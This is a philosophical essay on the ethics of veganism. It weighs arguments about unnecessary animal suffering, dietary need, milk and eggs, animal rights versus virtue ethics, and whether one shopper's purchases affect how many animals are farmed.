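Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to make animals suffer unnecessarily, but people mean different things by "unnecessary". DeGrazia calls a harm necessary only if human life or health requires it. Engel calls suffering unnecessary if it serves no good that outweighs and justifies it, so a painful root canal is necessary if nothing else will save the tooth. Francione and Charlton say that pleasure, amusement and convenience can't make suffering necessary, because otherwise no suffering would be unnecessary.

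Someone who takes pleasure into account can still call suffering unnecessary when people could have had the same pleasure without it, or when the suffering far outweighs the pleasure. Most people accept a little harm to animals for the sake of fun. A girl who rides a pony on Saturdays probably causes it some discomfort, and a family driving to the beach kills insects on the windscreen. DeGrazia and Huemer can both allow these harms while condemning battery cages. DeGrazia forbids only extensive harm, and Huemer compares the size of the harm with the size of the benefit.

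### Whether people need animal products

The fourth step is partly about nutrition. Singer dropped an appendix on the subject from the 1990 edition of *Animal Liberation* because he thought nobody still disputed that a vegetarian diet could be adequate. Deckers (2016), in *Animal (De)liberation*, points out that the important question is whether a vegan diet can be adequate, and that many people still believe it can't.

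Some of the evidence in the philosophical papers is weak. Engel claimed that eating meat harms people, citing a study of over 24,000 people in which vegan men had an 86 per cent lower death rate from coronary heart disease than the general population of California. But these men were Seventh-day Adventists, whose church discourages smoking and drinking, so their diet may explain only part of the difference. Engel and DeGrazia also mention vegetarian champions such as the hurdler Edwin Moses, who show that some people can thrive without meat but not that most can.

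The conclusions of dietetic associations are better evidence. The American Dietetic Association held in 1997 that appropriately planned vegetarian diets are healthful and nutritionally adequate. In 2025 its successor, the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, reached a similar conclusion about vegetarian and vegan diets for adults, but its position paper did not cover children or women who are pregnant or breastfeeding. The German Nutrition Society concluded in 2024 that a vegan diet can be good for healthy adults if they choose their food well and take vitamin B12. It found too little evidence to recommend for or against vegan diets for children and pregnant women. The British Dietetic Association is more confident and thinks well-planned vegan diets can suit people of all ages.

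Most healthy adults in rich countries can do without animal products if they plan their meals and take a B12 supplement. There is less evidence about small children, although that doesn't show that vegan diets harm them. As DeGrazia notes, people who accept only that animals have some moral status needn't take serious health risks for an animal's sake. His argument would therefore excuse a mother whose toddler did badly without milk or eggs. It also doesn't apply to people who can't get enough other food. Gunkel reports that more than a quarter of the world's population faces moderate or severe food insecurity, and many more people have no access to supplements or fortified foods.

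### Taste, tradition and jobs

People who don't need animal products most often eat them for the taste. Engel supposes that someone would get ten units of pleasure from beef tacos and nine from bean tostadas, so the beef adds only one. The real difference is larger for some people, and a keen cook who loves cheese might lose quite a lot by giving it up. But nobody thought that losing nearly all his enjoyment of chocolate gave Fred a good enough reason to torture puppies.

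Tradition also has value. A family that has always eaten turkey at Christmas would lose part of the occasion without it, though they could keep the dinner and change the main dish. DeGrazia, like Francione and Charlton, argues that tradition can't excuse serious harm, since it doesn't excuse human sacrifice or the oppression of women. Most people already accept this about other people's traditions. Norcross describes how several England footballers wrote to the South Korean government before the 2002 World Cup to protest about the treatment of dogs and cats raised for food. The players had grounds for complaint only if custom didn't justify such treatment, in which case the Koreans could have objected to the treatment of pigs in England. *Eating Animals is Immoral*, a textbook chapter, also rejects the defence that eating meat is natural, because plenty of violent behaviour is natural and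 people don't usually excuse it on that ground.

Jobs are a more serious matter, because the people who would lose them may have done nothing worse than take the work available. R. G. Frey emphasized this in his 1983 book *Rights, Killing, and Suffering*, listing the many groups besides farmers who would suffer if the meat industry collapsed. DeGrazia answers, as Singer did, that they would suffer these losses only once. He adds that there are limits to what anyone may do to others for profit or employment. In another of Norcross's stories, cocoamone production has become Alabama's leading industry. It would be good to help its workers find other jobs, but few people would want to keep the puppies suffering until every worker had found one.

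### Eggs and milk

DeGrazia, Engel, and Francione and Charlton all extend their arguments to eggs and milk. The argument is fairly easy to extend to eggs, because battery hens have some of the worst lives of any farm animals, and Engel reports that the American egg industry also killed 247 million male chicks in 1995. Some places have improved conditions for hens since these philosophers wrote. The European Union, for example, has banned the old battery cages since 2012, although it still allows larger cages.

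The typical dairy cow, as DeGrazia describes her, has a calf every year. Farmers take it away soon after birth, and she spends hours looking for it and bellowing. She often has a painful inflammation of the udder, and she is slaughtered at about four, although she could have lived to twenty or more. This harm is extensive, and it is unnecessary for adults who can live healthily without milk, so DeGrazia's argument implies that the milk is morally unacceptable.

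Singer's argument is weaker for milk. A modern American dairy cow gives roughly 10,000 litres a year, so a litre takes a little less than an hour of her life, while an egg takes a day and a half of a hen's life. The calves' suffering adds to the harm. Even so, a utilitarian who loved milk and thought that cows' lives were only moderately bad might conclude that drinking it did slightly more good than harm. Singer called it reasonable to "tackle the worst abuses first", and advised people to give up meat and intensively farmed eggs without insisting that they become vegans.

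### Reforming farms instead

Frey proposed in 1983 that if the problem with farms is that animals suffer on them, the remedy is to reduce their suffering. He thought that someone who cared about farm animals could keep eating meat while working for better conditions, and that once conditions were good enough, the argument from suffering would no longer give anyone a reason to abstain from meat.

Singer had already replied to a similar suggestion. He argued that people who keep eating animals will come to see them as things to use and won't look very critically at small changes that keep meat cheap, so even humane farms may gradually turn back into factory farms. He admitted that he had criticised slippery-slope arguments about euthanasia and might not have been critical enough of this one. The European ban on battery cages suggests that this decline isn't inevitable, since Europeans improved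 conditions for hens without giving up eggs.

A simpler answer to Frey is that people can campaign for better farms and also stop buying from bad ones. Nobody would be satisfied if Fred joined a campaign for a kinder way of producing cocoamone but went on using puppies until it succeeded. Singer thought that campaigners are more persuasive if they don't eat the animals they are trying to protect, though he conceded that a skilled lobbyist might achieve more by politics than by diet. But Frey is right that an argument based only on suffering would have little force against good farms, and that a vegan would then need some other objection, probably to the killing.

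Nick Zangwill goes further than Frey. In *Our Moral Duty to Eat Meat* (2021), he argues that people ought to eat animals that have had good lives, because these animals would never have lived if people didn't eat them. Even if that is correct, it doesn't justify eating animals whose lives are bad, and Zangwill doesn't defend factory farming. Someone who followed his advice would have to give up most of the meat in an ordinary supermarket.

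### The human right to health care

A case for veganism can also appeal to rights without giving any to animals. Deckers bases much of his argument on a human right to health care. He doesn't think there can be a right to health, because nobody can control all the causes of illness. Following Raz, he thinks that people have duties to protect each other's important interests when this isn't unreasonably demanding, and good health is about as important as an interest can be. He then describes how animal farming damages health around the world, through diseases that pass from animals to people, the degradation of land, the pollution of water and the burning of fossil fuels. He concludes that people in situations like his own should be vegans, and even defends a qualified legal ban on animal products. (His definition of veganism allows honey.)

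The objection that giving up cheese isn't "health care", which usually means doctors and medicines, is mostly about wording. If a factory poisoned a village's water, the villagers could complain that it had damaged their health, whether or not they had a right to "health care". A more important objection is that the damage varies so much from one food to another. Chickens generally produce less greenhouse gas than cattle for the same amount of meat, and a few backyard hens or a bed of mussels might threaten nobody's health. Concern for human health therefore gives people a reason to eat far fewer animal products, and perhaps to give up beef, but it is less clear that it requires veganism. Deckers also makes a separate argument based on the animals' interests.

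### Many small pleasures against one animal's pain

Suppose a single puppy could supply enough cocoamone to give a million people a slightly better dessert. Most people would probably still object to torturing it. If they would object no matter how many people enjoyed the dessert, they seem to believe the puppy has something close to a moral right. The arguments from common belief may therefore depend implicitly on rights.

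This isn't true of Norcross, who thinks it makes no important difference whether people talk about rights here. He also argued in a 1997 paper that it could be permissible to let someone die to prevent enough headaches. If small pains can add up in this way, small pleasures presumably can too, so he would probably have to allow that some number of desserts could justify torturing the puppy. Engel's definition of unnecessary suffering has the same implication, unless he denies that a huge number of small pleasures amounts to a "greater" good.

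DeGrazia's definition doesn't have this implication. Nobody needs a better dessert to stay alive or healthy, so the number of people who want one makes no difference. He also thinks cruelty wrongs the animal itself. A duty to an animal that people's pleasures can't override looks very much like a right, although a limited one, since people's need for food or medicine could override it. DeGrazia says he doesn't assume animals have rights, but he means rights of a stronger kind, which generally block appeals to what is best for society.

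*The Core Argument for Veganism* (Bruers, 2015) states such a right explicitly. Bruers holds that nobody may use a victim's body against the victim's will for purposes that aren't vital, if the victim loses much more than each of those who benefit would lose by going without. Because he compares the victim with each beneficiary separately, increasing the number of people who would eat a pig does not strengthen the case for killing it.

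Someone who does not accept a right to life might still think that the pleasure of a million slightly better desserts cannot outweigh a puppy's agony. If she also thinks that serious harms add up, she would let a vet kill one healthy dog to save three others, which a believer in the dog's right to life would normally forbid. The arguments from common belief therefore need weaker premises than Regan's theory, even if they imply that small pleasures cannot add up to justify serious harm.

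Most farmed land animals are chickens, and each provides only a few meals, so the problem of people's combined pleasure outweighing an animal's suffering hardly arises for them. A utilitarian who adds up every pleasure can still condemn factory-farmed chicken and battery eggs. The balance is closest for milk, because one cow's suffering is spread over thousands of litres. A vegan who wants to rule out milk however much pleasure it gives may therefore need to say that the cow has something like a right.

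## What talk of rights adds to talk of wrong treatment

Some philosophers who object to factory farming think it is a mistake to argue about whether animals have rights. They say people can see that a battery cage is cruel without settling that question or adding up everyone's pleasures and pains. If so, a vegan might be able to avoid the dispute altogether.

### Asking whether it is callous

Rosalind Hursthouse is a virtue ethicist, so she decides what to do by asking what someone with a good character would do. In *Applying Virtue Ethics to Our Treatment of the Other Animals*, Hursthouse (2006) says she can't honestly deny that farm animals suffer terribly or that the farms are cruel, and that she couldn't shrug off the suffering without being callous. She doesn't run a farm herself, but she argues that a man who enjoyed what slaves produced could hardly call himself just, even if he never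 owned any. She likes meat a lot but doesn't need it, and she thinks that pursuing this pleasure regardless of the suffering would be greedy and self-indulgent.

Hursthouse's conclusion depends on circumstances. She thinks a hungry person who eats whatever an aid agency provides isn't callous, and that a vegetarian might politely eat the meat at a dinner party if the hosts don't yet know she has given it up. This suggests that Hursthouse sees eating meat as less serious than Regan does, since nobody who thought animals had a right to life like a person's would eat meat out of politeness.

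Regan objected that people are cruel only if they enjoy the suffering they cause or are indifferent to it, so a slaughterman who regrets the animals' pain isn't cruel. Hursthouse replies that courts can convict people of cruelty to animals without proving that they meant any harm. On her account, an act is cruel if it inflicts pain for a purpose that doesn't justify it. This is a good reply, but it brings back some of what she wanted to avoid. If a farmer says that cheap eggs justify the cage, Hursthouse has to say why they don't, and her answer will depend on how much a hen's pain matters.

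Hursthouse could answer that people can judge this without ranking hens and humans. Ranking does seem a crude method. Most people would say that she matters more than her cat, but she can't decide from that whether to go back into a burning house for it. She thinks she might be right to take a small risk, because it is her cat and she has accepted responsibility for it. Still, to judge whether a risk is reasonable, she needs some idea of how much the cat matters.

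Hursthouse's approach also condemns some things that violate no rights. In *Virtue Ethics and the Treatment of Animals* (2011), she says it would be arrogant and self-indulgent to genetically engineer farm animals that feel nothing so that people could eat meat without guilt, though she accepts that this wouldn't violate any animal's rights. It is hard to see why it would be worse than growing meat from cells, unless an animal that feels nothing still has a good that people should respect.

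Hursthouse's strongest complaint comes from her teaching. Many of her students grew uncomfortable about farming and were drawn towards vegetarianism. Then they came across the claim that laboratory animals have the same moral status as humans, so that scientists should either experiment on brain-damaged orphans instead or stop altogether. The students used this as an excuse to dismiss everything they had learned about farms as well. Hursthouse compares insisting on equal status to shouting "Abolition! All or nothing", and prefers the methods of the American campaigner Henry Spira. He asked the cosmetics company Revlon to pay for research into alternatives to one test on rabbits' eyes, rather than to stop testing on animals, and Revlon agreed.

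Edmundson treats the students' reaction as an objection to animal rights, although Hursthouse blames it on claims about equal status. He replies that rights needn't be absolute. Americans' right to free speech, for example, doesn't allow them to falsely shout "Fire!" in a crowded theatre. An animal's right could give way to important medical research and still rule out making bacon. The students' inference was also bad, as Hursthouse tried to show them, because an argument about farms can be sound even if one about laboratories isn't. Her story is a reason to be careful about when to mention rights, but not a reason to think that animals lack them.

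### What people take a person to be

The philosopher Cora Diamond was a vegetarian who disliked the usual arguments for vegetarianism. In *Eating Meat and Eating People*, Diamond (1978) argues that Singer and Regan begin in the wrong place when they ask why we don't kill humans for food. We also don't eat people who have died in car accidents, or our own amputated limbs, though doing so wouldn't violate anyone's right to life. People would be distressed to think that someone might eat them after their deaths, but Diamond thinks this is because of what it is to eat a dead person. She thinks we don't eat people because we take a person to be "not something to eat".

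Diamond says much the same about pets. Naming a dog and letting it into the house is part of what makes it a pet, and people don't first examine its abilities and conclude that they owe it these things. Parents hold a funeral for a baby who lived two days but not for a puppy, and the baby's interests don't explain the difference. Diamond thinks our idea of a human being comes from practices like these. She worries that vegetarians who describe humans as just one species of animal weaken the idea that makes people care about each other.

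People can extend some of these attitudes to animals by seeing them as fellow creatures. Diamond takes the idea partly from a poem by Walter de la Mare, which calls a titmouse "this tiny son of life". Someone who sees a bird in this way may enjoy its company, pity it in winter, and respect its independent life. Diamond doesn't think an argument can force anyone to see a bird this way. George Orwell wrote that in the Spanish Civil War he couldn't shoot an enemy soldier who was holding up his trousers as he ran, because the man was "visibly a fellow-creature". Another soldier might have fired and still understood why Orwell didn't.

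The danger is that people's practices may be bad. In a slave society, people learn what a slave is partly by watching how others treat slaves. Diamond replies that even a hard-headed slaveholder would think his neighbour foolish for freeing his slaves, but mad for freeing his cows. The slaveholder knows that slaves are people and withholds the treatment he knows people usually get. This may be true of slaveholders, but a farmer who thinks it mad to free cows might also be mistaken, and to show him this we would have to point to something about the cows, such as their ability to suffer. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) defends this sort of approach, called moral individualism, and argues that sharing in a human way of life isn't enough to give someone a higher moral status than every animal.

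Diamond seems right about corpses, and her view explains why many vegetarians would feel uneasy about eating even a lamb killed by a car. But the reason not to eat people may differ from the reason not to kill them. Some societies have eaten their dead in solemn rituals. If a man in such a society killed his neighbour for the meat, he would still wrong the neighbour.

Her view also supports veganism less than it might appear to. She admits that people who see animals as fellow creatures very often eat them, though they expect hunters to hunt fairly and farmers not to mistreat their animals. One of her friends raised pigs, gave them quite a good life and shot them himself. The attitude excludes treating an animal as merely a stage in the production of meat. Even if we came to see a cow as not something to eat, we might still drink her milk, as babies drink their mothers' milk although people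 aren't something to eat either.

Anderson (2005), in *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life*, agrees with Diamond about why we don't eat people, but she still thinks animals have rights. If someone sprayed graffiti on a dog, the dog might not mind, but Anderson is willing to say that this would violate its right to dignified treatment. She thinks animals' rights depend partly on their relations with people. For example, a bear in a zoo has a right to food from its keepers, but a wild bear has no right to be fed by anyone. On her view, what people take animals to be can help determine which rights they have, so we can accept Diamond's observations and still talk of rights.

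### Midgley's refusal to take sides

The British philosopher Mary Midgley refused to choose between utilitarians and rights theorists. When a reviewer of her book *Animals and Why They Matter* complained about this, she answered in a letter that it was foolish to think morality could be reduced to one basic form. The early utilitarians were reformers concerned with matters such as punishment, where consequences are especially important. She thought they went wrong by making consequences the test of everything, and that their opponents then made the same mistake with other principles. She preferred to accept each side's good point and ignore its claim that nothing else counts.

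This is sensible for farming, because both sides condemn most of it. It is less helpful where they disagree, such as over whether a vet may kill one healthy dog to save three. Midgley could decide such cases one at a time, but she would still need to decide whether the dog has a claim that the benefit to the others doesn't override. She also says that the language of rights has its place, so she isn't really setting rights aside.

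The reviewer also complained that Midgley didn't say how far people should change their treatment of animals. Midgley replied that she had tried to demolish the usual justifications for that treatment and let her readers work out how to live without them. One reader wrote that her book had forced him to change his life. He became an organic farmer in the Hebrides and campaigned for farm animals. Another reader might have become a vegan, and Midgley gives little guidance about which of them would have understood her better.

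### What rights are for

Edmundson asks whether animals need rights, and begins with what rights do for people. He describes several functions, most of which are useless to an animal:

| What a right can do | Example | Why an animal does or doesn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that an act is permissible | Living in one's own house | It can't do wrong, so it needs no permission |
| Limit how others may respond to a wrong | Voting for a racist candidate | It does no wrong for others to respond to |
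| Enable the holder to carry out duties | A police officer's right to make an arrest | It has no duties |
| Give the holder power to consent or transfer | Selling a house | It can't consent to anything |
| Protect the holder's interests | Not being tortured | People can harm its interests |

Only the protective function is left, and a sceptic will say that animals could have the same protection if people simply agreed that hurting them is wrong. Edmundson takes this objection seriously. Hindus avoid eating cows out of reverence, while Jews and Muslims avoid eating pigs because they consider them unclean. Both rules protect the animals from slaughter equally well, and the reason behind the rule makes no difference to them.

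He answers that rights express respect. A duty that concerns pigs but isn't owed to them can express disgust at them, but someone who thinks he owes it to a pig not to hurt it must think that the pig matters. He also thinks it takes more to justify wronging someone than to justify an act that is wrong but wrongs nobody. A hiker who is painfully hungry and hours from his next meal might be justified in eating a rare wild plant, but not if it belongs to someone else.

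The sceptic may reply that this kind of respect makes sense only between beings who can hold each other responsible. A drowning swimmer can be grateful to a dolphin that nudges him towards the shore, but he can't resent one that swims past. Edmundson points out that this requirement would also exclude people with very severe mental disabilities. The sceptic could say that we should treat these people *as if* they had rights, but Edmundson thinks it makes better sense to say we should treat them this way because they do have rights. He says the same about animals.

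Edmundson gives two further reasons why animals need rights. One is that recognising a right can lead people to see new duties. A farmer who thinks he owes his hens only food and water may stop there. If he thinks they have a right to decent treatment, then learning that hens need to dustbathe gives him a reason to do more. The other reason draws on the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's argument that people who love each other still need rights to fall back on if the love fails. Hursthouse recommends "respectful love" for animals, but few people feel any affection for the hens that lay their eggs, so, as Edmundson points out, there is no love to fall back from in the first place.

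Hursthouse can reply that people should be kind even when they don't feel like it, and that someone who doesn't care about hens can still see that hurting them would be callous. The point about new duties isn't decisive either, since compassion could also lead a farmer to find out what his hens need. The point about respect is more important. If the farmer wrongs his hens, a theory that mentions only his bad character leaves out the wrong done to them.

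### Whether duties to animals are already rights

Bentham would have pointed out that animals might need rights without having any. Beauchamp (1997), in *Opposing views on animal experimentation*, argues that they do have rights. The argument is that animals can feel pain, so morality protects them and people have obligations to them. Since obligations and rights are correlative, meaning that they come in pairs, animals have rights.

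Edmundson thinks a duty does not always imply a right. We have a duty not to scribble on the *Mona Lisa*, but the painting has no right against scribbling. Beauchamp answers that his argument covers only obligations *to* an animal, not those that merely concern it, and nobody owes a painting anything. So Edmundson offers a second example. You owe it to an absent friend to defend him when people criticise him, but it seems too much to say he has a right to this.

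That example isn't very convincing. If your friend found out that you had said nothing while others slandered him, he could reproach you on his own behalf, which a stranger who overheard the conversation could not. That looks very much like having a claim. He can't force you to defend him, but plenty of claims are unenforceable. Edmundson himself says that he has a moral right to expect a friend to return his calls, although no court would enforce it.

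Beauchamp is therefore probably correct if "right" means only a claim in Hohfeld's sense. But a moral right is supposed to be hard to override for the benefit of others, and his argument doesn't show that animals' claims are. Singer could agree that a hen has a claim to equal consideration and still think that a large enough benefit to others would justify hurting her. Anyone who agrees with DeGrazia that cruelty wrongs the animal itself has accepted that animals have claims, but may not have accepted that those claims are strong.

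### What a case for veganism loses without rights

A vegan who mentions only greed and callousness has trouble explaining what people owe to the animals they have already harmed. Suppose a farmer, ashamed of his battery cages, decides to close the farm. If his only fault was cruelty, he could send the hens to a painless slaughter and resolve to be a better man. But if he has wronged the hens, he probably owes them something, perhaps a few comfortable years in a sanctuary. The hens can't demand this, any more than the tenant in Feinberg's Nowheresville could, but someone else could demand it for them. According to Bioethics Today's *Philosopher Calls for End to Animal Experimentation (and more)*, Korsgaard also argues that our duties to animals are not mere kindness, because animals have claims against humanity as a whole. Still, a vegan could avoid the problem by saying that people owe duties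 to hens, without saying that the hens' claims are hard to override.

Resistance to trade-offs is harder to do without, partly because people weigh costs and benefits badly when they stand to gain. Francione observes in *Animal Rights Theory and Utilitarianism* that animals are likely to fare worse even under a theory that also lets human interests be traded away, because humans do the evaluating. A woman who loves cheese has an obvious motive to overestimate how much she would miss it and to underestimate how much a cow minds losing her calf. We don't let a judge try a case in which he has money at stake, however honest he is. If the cow has a right, the woman doesn't have to make this comparison every time she shops.

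She has the same problem if she asks whether she is being greedy, since few people judge their own greed strictly. Hursthouse relies on honesty, and her argument works well on an honest reader. But once someone allows an exception for dinner parties, they can easily find others.

Rights don't remove this bias completely. People can decide that animals have no rights, or give those rights so little weight that they never prevent people from doing what they want. A utilitarian can also guard against bias by following firm rules. In *A utilitarian case for animal rights*, Sebo (2019) argues that utilitarians come much closer to the conclusions of animal rights theorists when they consider indirect effects, such as how a policy shapes people's attitudes. A utilitarian whose rule is "never farm animals" will behave much like someone who believes in rights. But she has to be ready to give up that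 rule if she becomes convinced that another would do more good, and her own interests, such as enjoying cheese, may make her too easy to convince.

Legal enforcement depends less on moral rights. Countries had laws against cruelty long before any court recognised an animal's rights, and the law also protects paintings from defacement, though paintings have no rights. Rights do affect who can go to court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases in New York in which the Nonhuman Rights Project asked courts to recognise particular chimpanzees as legal persons, so that people could seek a remedy on their behalf. Stucki's *Towards a Theory of Legal Animal Rights* argues that moral rights alone give animals too little practical protection, and that legal rights would be easier to enforce. Bentham's example shows that someone can support such legal rights without believing in moral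 ones.

A vegan who wants to ban factory farms has to explain why the state should interfere with what people eat. Many people think the state shouldn't pass laws against greed or gluttony, but they usually accept that it may stop one person from wronging another. So a vegan has a better argument for a ban if she can say that farmers wrong their hens, whether or not she also says that the hens have strong rights.

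Campaigners often use the word "rights" without meaning anything so precise. John and Sebo (2020), in *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals*, note that Singer often gets credit for starting the modern animal rights movement, although he is a utilitarian. Singer called the language of rights "a convenient political shorthand". But someone who hears that hens have rights may reasonably take this to mean that the hens' interests can't simply be outweighed, which Singer doesn't believe.

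## Whether one person's purchases matter

A shopper can accept that chicken farming is wrong and still wonder why she shouldn't buy a chicken. The bird is already dead, and in a country that eats billions of chickens a year, nobody will notice whether she buys it. Norcross said that Fred, who tortures puppies so that he can taste chocolate, would be no better if he hired someone else to do it. But hiring someone would make more puppies suffer, while buying a chicken may not change how many chickens suffer.

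The inefficacy objection is that one person's purchases may do little or nothing to prevent animal suffering. *‘Pass the cocoamone, please’*, a reply to Norcross, argues that not eating meat prevents so little suffering that nobody should defend vegetarianism on that basis. The objection is especially awkward for utilitarians because they judge acts by their effects.

### Singer's ten chickens

In *Animal Liberation*, Singer assumed that each new vegetarian slightly reduces the number of animals farmers breed, and he mentioned George Bernard Shaw's remark that a herd of grateful animals would follow him to his grave. Several critics objected, and by 1980 Singer agreed that he had misstated the argument, because one customer among millions makes so little difference that nobody can say it affects the number of animals. Peter Wenz, one of the critics, pointed out that a change in demand below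 a certain threshold has no effect on production.

Singer then used these thresholds in his own defence. If enough people gave up chicken, there would be fewer chicken farms, so at some point one more vegetarian must tip the balance. Suppose that one vegetarian in 10,000 does this, and thereby saves 100,000 birds from life on a factory farm. (Singer invented the figures, and "saves" here means that the birds never hatch.) Nobody knows which vegetarian it will be, so each can expect to save

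1/10,000 × 100,000 = 10 birds.

A utilitarian who doesn't know the outcome weighs each possible effect by its probability. She therefore values this small chance of saving 100,000 birds as much as saving ten for certain.

Kagan gave a more general version in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). He imagined a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 and calls for another crate whenever he has sold 25. A light above the counter is green most of the time but turns yellow when he has sold 24. A customer can buy a chicken under a green light without affecting anything, but buying one under a yellow light causes 25 more to suffer. Real counters have no such light, so a customer knows only that she has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens.

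The same reasoning works for numbers other than 25. If every *T*th purchase leads farmers to raise another *T* chickens, a customer has a 1 in *T* chance of adding *T* chickens, so the expected increase is one chicken whatever *T* is. Kagan therefore thought she could know that buying a chicken has bad expected results without knowing what *T* is. He did assume that butchers order about as many chickens as they sell, to avoid running out or being left with rotting birds.

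### Richard's T-shirts

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this reasoning is invalid. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts at the start of each month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. A neighbour burns the rest. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month. One customer could in principle cross this threshold, but someone who knows how Richard's business works knows that the chance of being customer number 18,001 is far smaller than 1 in 5,000. So buying a T-shirt adds almost nothing, in expectation, to the number he prints.

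Budolfson argues that Kagan wrongly assumed that the expected effect of one purchase equals the average effect of many. An imaginary shop shows when this assumption is true. Every Saturday, the owner adds up the week's sales and orders one crate of 25 chickens for every 25 sold, ignoring any remainder. Over the long run, farmers raise one more chicken for each extra chicken he sells, so the average effect is one chicken. But one purchase matters only if it brings the week's total to a multiple of 25, and the chance of that depends on how many chickens other people buy.

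| What the shopper believes | Chance of adding a crate | Extra chickens per crate | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others will buy 100 to 199, all equally likely | 4 in 100 | 25 | 1 |
| Others will almost certainly buy 130 to 139, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of 149 | 1 in 1,000 | 25 | 0.025 |
| Others will buy 145 to 149, all equally likely | 1 in 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Others will buy 100 to 199, but farmers replace only part of each crate | 4 in 100 | 19 | 0.76 |

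The expected effect of a purchase equals the average effect when the shopper has no idea how close the shop is to ordering its next crate. It can be much smaller if she knows the shop is far from ordering, and much larger if she knows it is close.

Budolfson thinks real shoppers can know that they are nowhere near the threshold at which one purchase would change production. Some meat always passes its sell-by date in a wholesaler's locker or on a supermarket shelf and ends up as dog food. He calls this slack a buffer and thinks it exists at every stage between the shopper and the farm, so the effect of one purchase will almost certainly disappear before it reaches the farm. He compares the purchase to a vote in an election where one candidate has a reliable lead.

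He also doubts that a purchase would change much on the farm even if its effects reached that far. Suppose it raised the price of cattle by a cent. Ranchers mostly raise as many cattle as they can afford to feed, or as many as their grazing permits allow, and accept whatever price they get. If conditions get worse, some simply feed the herd less.

*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) points out that such buffers would give a group as much reason not to abstain as they give an individual. If 10,000 people could give up chicken without causing any farm to raise fewer birds, a utilitarian shouldn't recommend that the group do so either. This may answer the charge that utilitarians treat individuals and groups inconsistently, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to be vegan.

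### What shoppers know

The T-shirt example depends on how much the customer knows about Richard. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers move the thresholds further apart but don't remove them. A shopper can know that she is far from a threshold only if she knows roughly where it is and how much everyone else will buy. Hedden thinks not even industry experts know this about chicken. He concedes that no argument could show, without facts about the market, that buying a chicken always has bad expected effects. But he thinks that shoppers, given what they know, are in roughly the position Kagan described.

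In *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018), McMullen and Halteman, an economist and a philosopher, make a similar point about waste. If a supermarket throws away 50 chickens a week however many it sells, a shopper can't tell from the waste whether her purchase will change the next order. A full bin might even mean that the manager has been ordering too much and is about to cut back. They also think buying chicken differs from voting, because votes don't carry over to the next election. If a shopper leaves a chicken on the shelf and the manager doesn't change his order that day, he still has one more chicken in stock when he next decides how many to order.

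They reply that the farmers who matter are those only just staying in business, not the typical farmer. Most farmers absorb the loss when prices fall and carry on, as Budolfson says. Chicken and cattle farming are competitive businesses with low profits, though, so some farmers are always close to giving up. A small drop in demand may cause one of them to sell his land or miss out on another contract to raise birds. Hedden adds that lower profits this year leave ranchers with less money to buy and feed cattle next year. Both replies concern what happens over several months or years, while Budolfson's evidence about ranchers is mostly about the short term.

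McMullen and Halteman also estimate the size of a real threshold. A large American chicken grower raises about 329,000 birds a year, or roughly 900 a day. If the smallest change a distributor can make is to deliver a grower's next flock a day late, a shopper has about a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds. They think farmers raise close to one more chicken in the long run for each one people buy.

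Budolfson has a possible answer to the point about ignorance. Richard prints many more T-shirts than he expects to sell, so a customer who knows only this can tell that sales are probably far from the threshold, even if she has no idea what the numbers are. If shops and farms all did the same, shoppers wouldn't need detailed knowledge. Hedden sees little reason to think chicken producers behave this way, since there are many of them and none controls the total. The suggestion is also odd because demand for chicken changes from year to year. A firm that wants to keep a comfortable surplus has to adjust its orders as its sales change, so its orders still depend on its sales.

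Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, illustrate this with two shops. Frugalmart orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell, and ProdigalCo orders a thousand more than it expects to sell. ProdigalCo wastes far more chickens, but one extra sale this month changes its next order by as much as it would change Frugalmart's.

### How far production falls

The economists Norwood and Lusk, in *Compassion, by the Pound*, estimated what happens when someone gives up an animal product. They didn't expect production to fall by the whole amount, because when one person stops buying beef, the price drops slightly and other people buy a little more. The size of this effect depends on how strongly customers and farmers respond to prices. Tomasik (2009), in *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*, reproduces their results from a draft of the book:

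| Someone gives up | Total consumption falls by |
|---|---|
| One pound of milk | 0.56 pounds |
| One pound of beef | 0.68 pounds |
| One pound of veal | 0.69 pounds |
| One pound of pork | 0.74 pounds |
| One pound of chicken | 0.76 pounds |
| One egg | 0.91 eggs |

These figures slightly weaken the utilitarian case against milk, which was already the most finely balanced. Giving up a litre of milk would prevent only about half an hour of a dairy cow's life instead of nearly an hour, while giving up an egg would still prevent most of the day and a half that a battery hen spends producing it. If McMullen and Halteman are right about the long run, the true figures are higher.

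Economists get estimates like these by studying whole markets, so Budolfson could accept them all and still deny that they apply to one shopper. Isaacs and colleagues reply in two ways. First, suppose that Americans bought a million more chickens in a week, scattered around the country. By Norwood and Lusk's estimate, farmers would raise about 760,000 more. That total is the sum of the expected effects of a million single purchases, so they can't all be close to zero. The extra purchases come to fewer than three per supermarket, so it would be strange if yours had almost no expected effect while one made two or three sales later at the same shop had a large one.

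The second argument relies on uncertainty. Suppose that your best guess for the number of chickens Americans will eat this year is 9.6 billion, and you are 95 per cent sure that it is within about 20 million of that. Production might respond to demand in large, irregular jumps, but you don't know where in this range you are, so for you the jumps and the flat stretches mostly average out. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that the expected effect of buying one chicken is then at least

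0.76 − (0.04 × 2) = 0.68 chickens.

Here 0.04 is the probability that the total falls within the most likely million-chicken range, and 2 is a generous upper limit on the average effect of each purchase. The calculation assumes that where the jumps occur doesn't depend on how many chickens people buy, and Richard's business would violate this assumption.

They also answer the point about long supply chains. If shops sent their orders by carrier pigeon and wholesalers passed them on by skywriting, and each method worked only one time in ten, only one order in a hundred would get through. That would make a single purchase much less effective, but it would reduce the effect of a million purchases by the same proportion, and the evidence from whole markets is that large changes in demand do reach producers.

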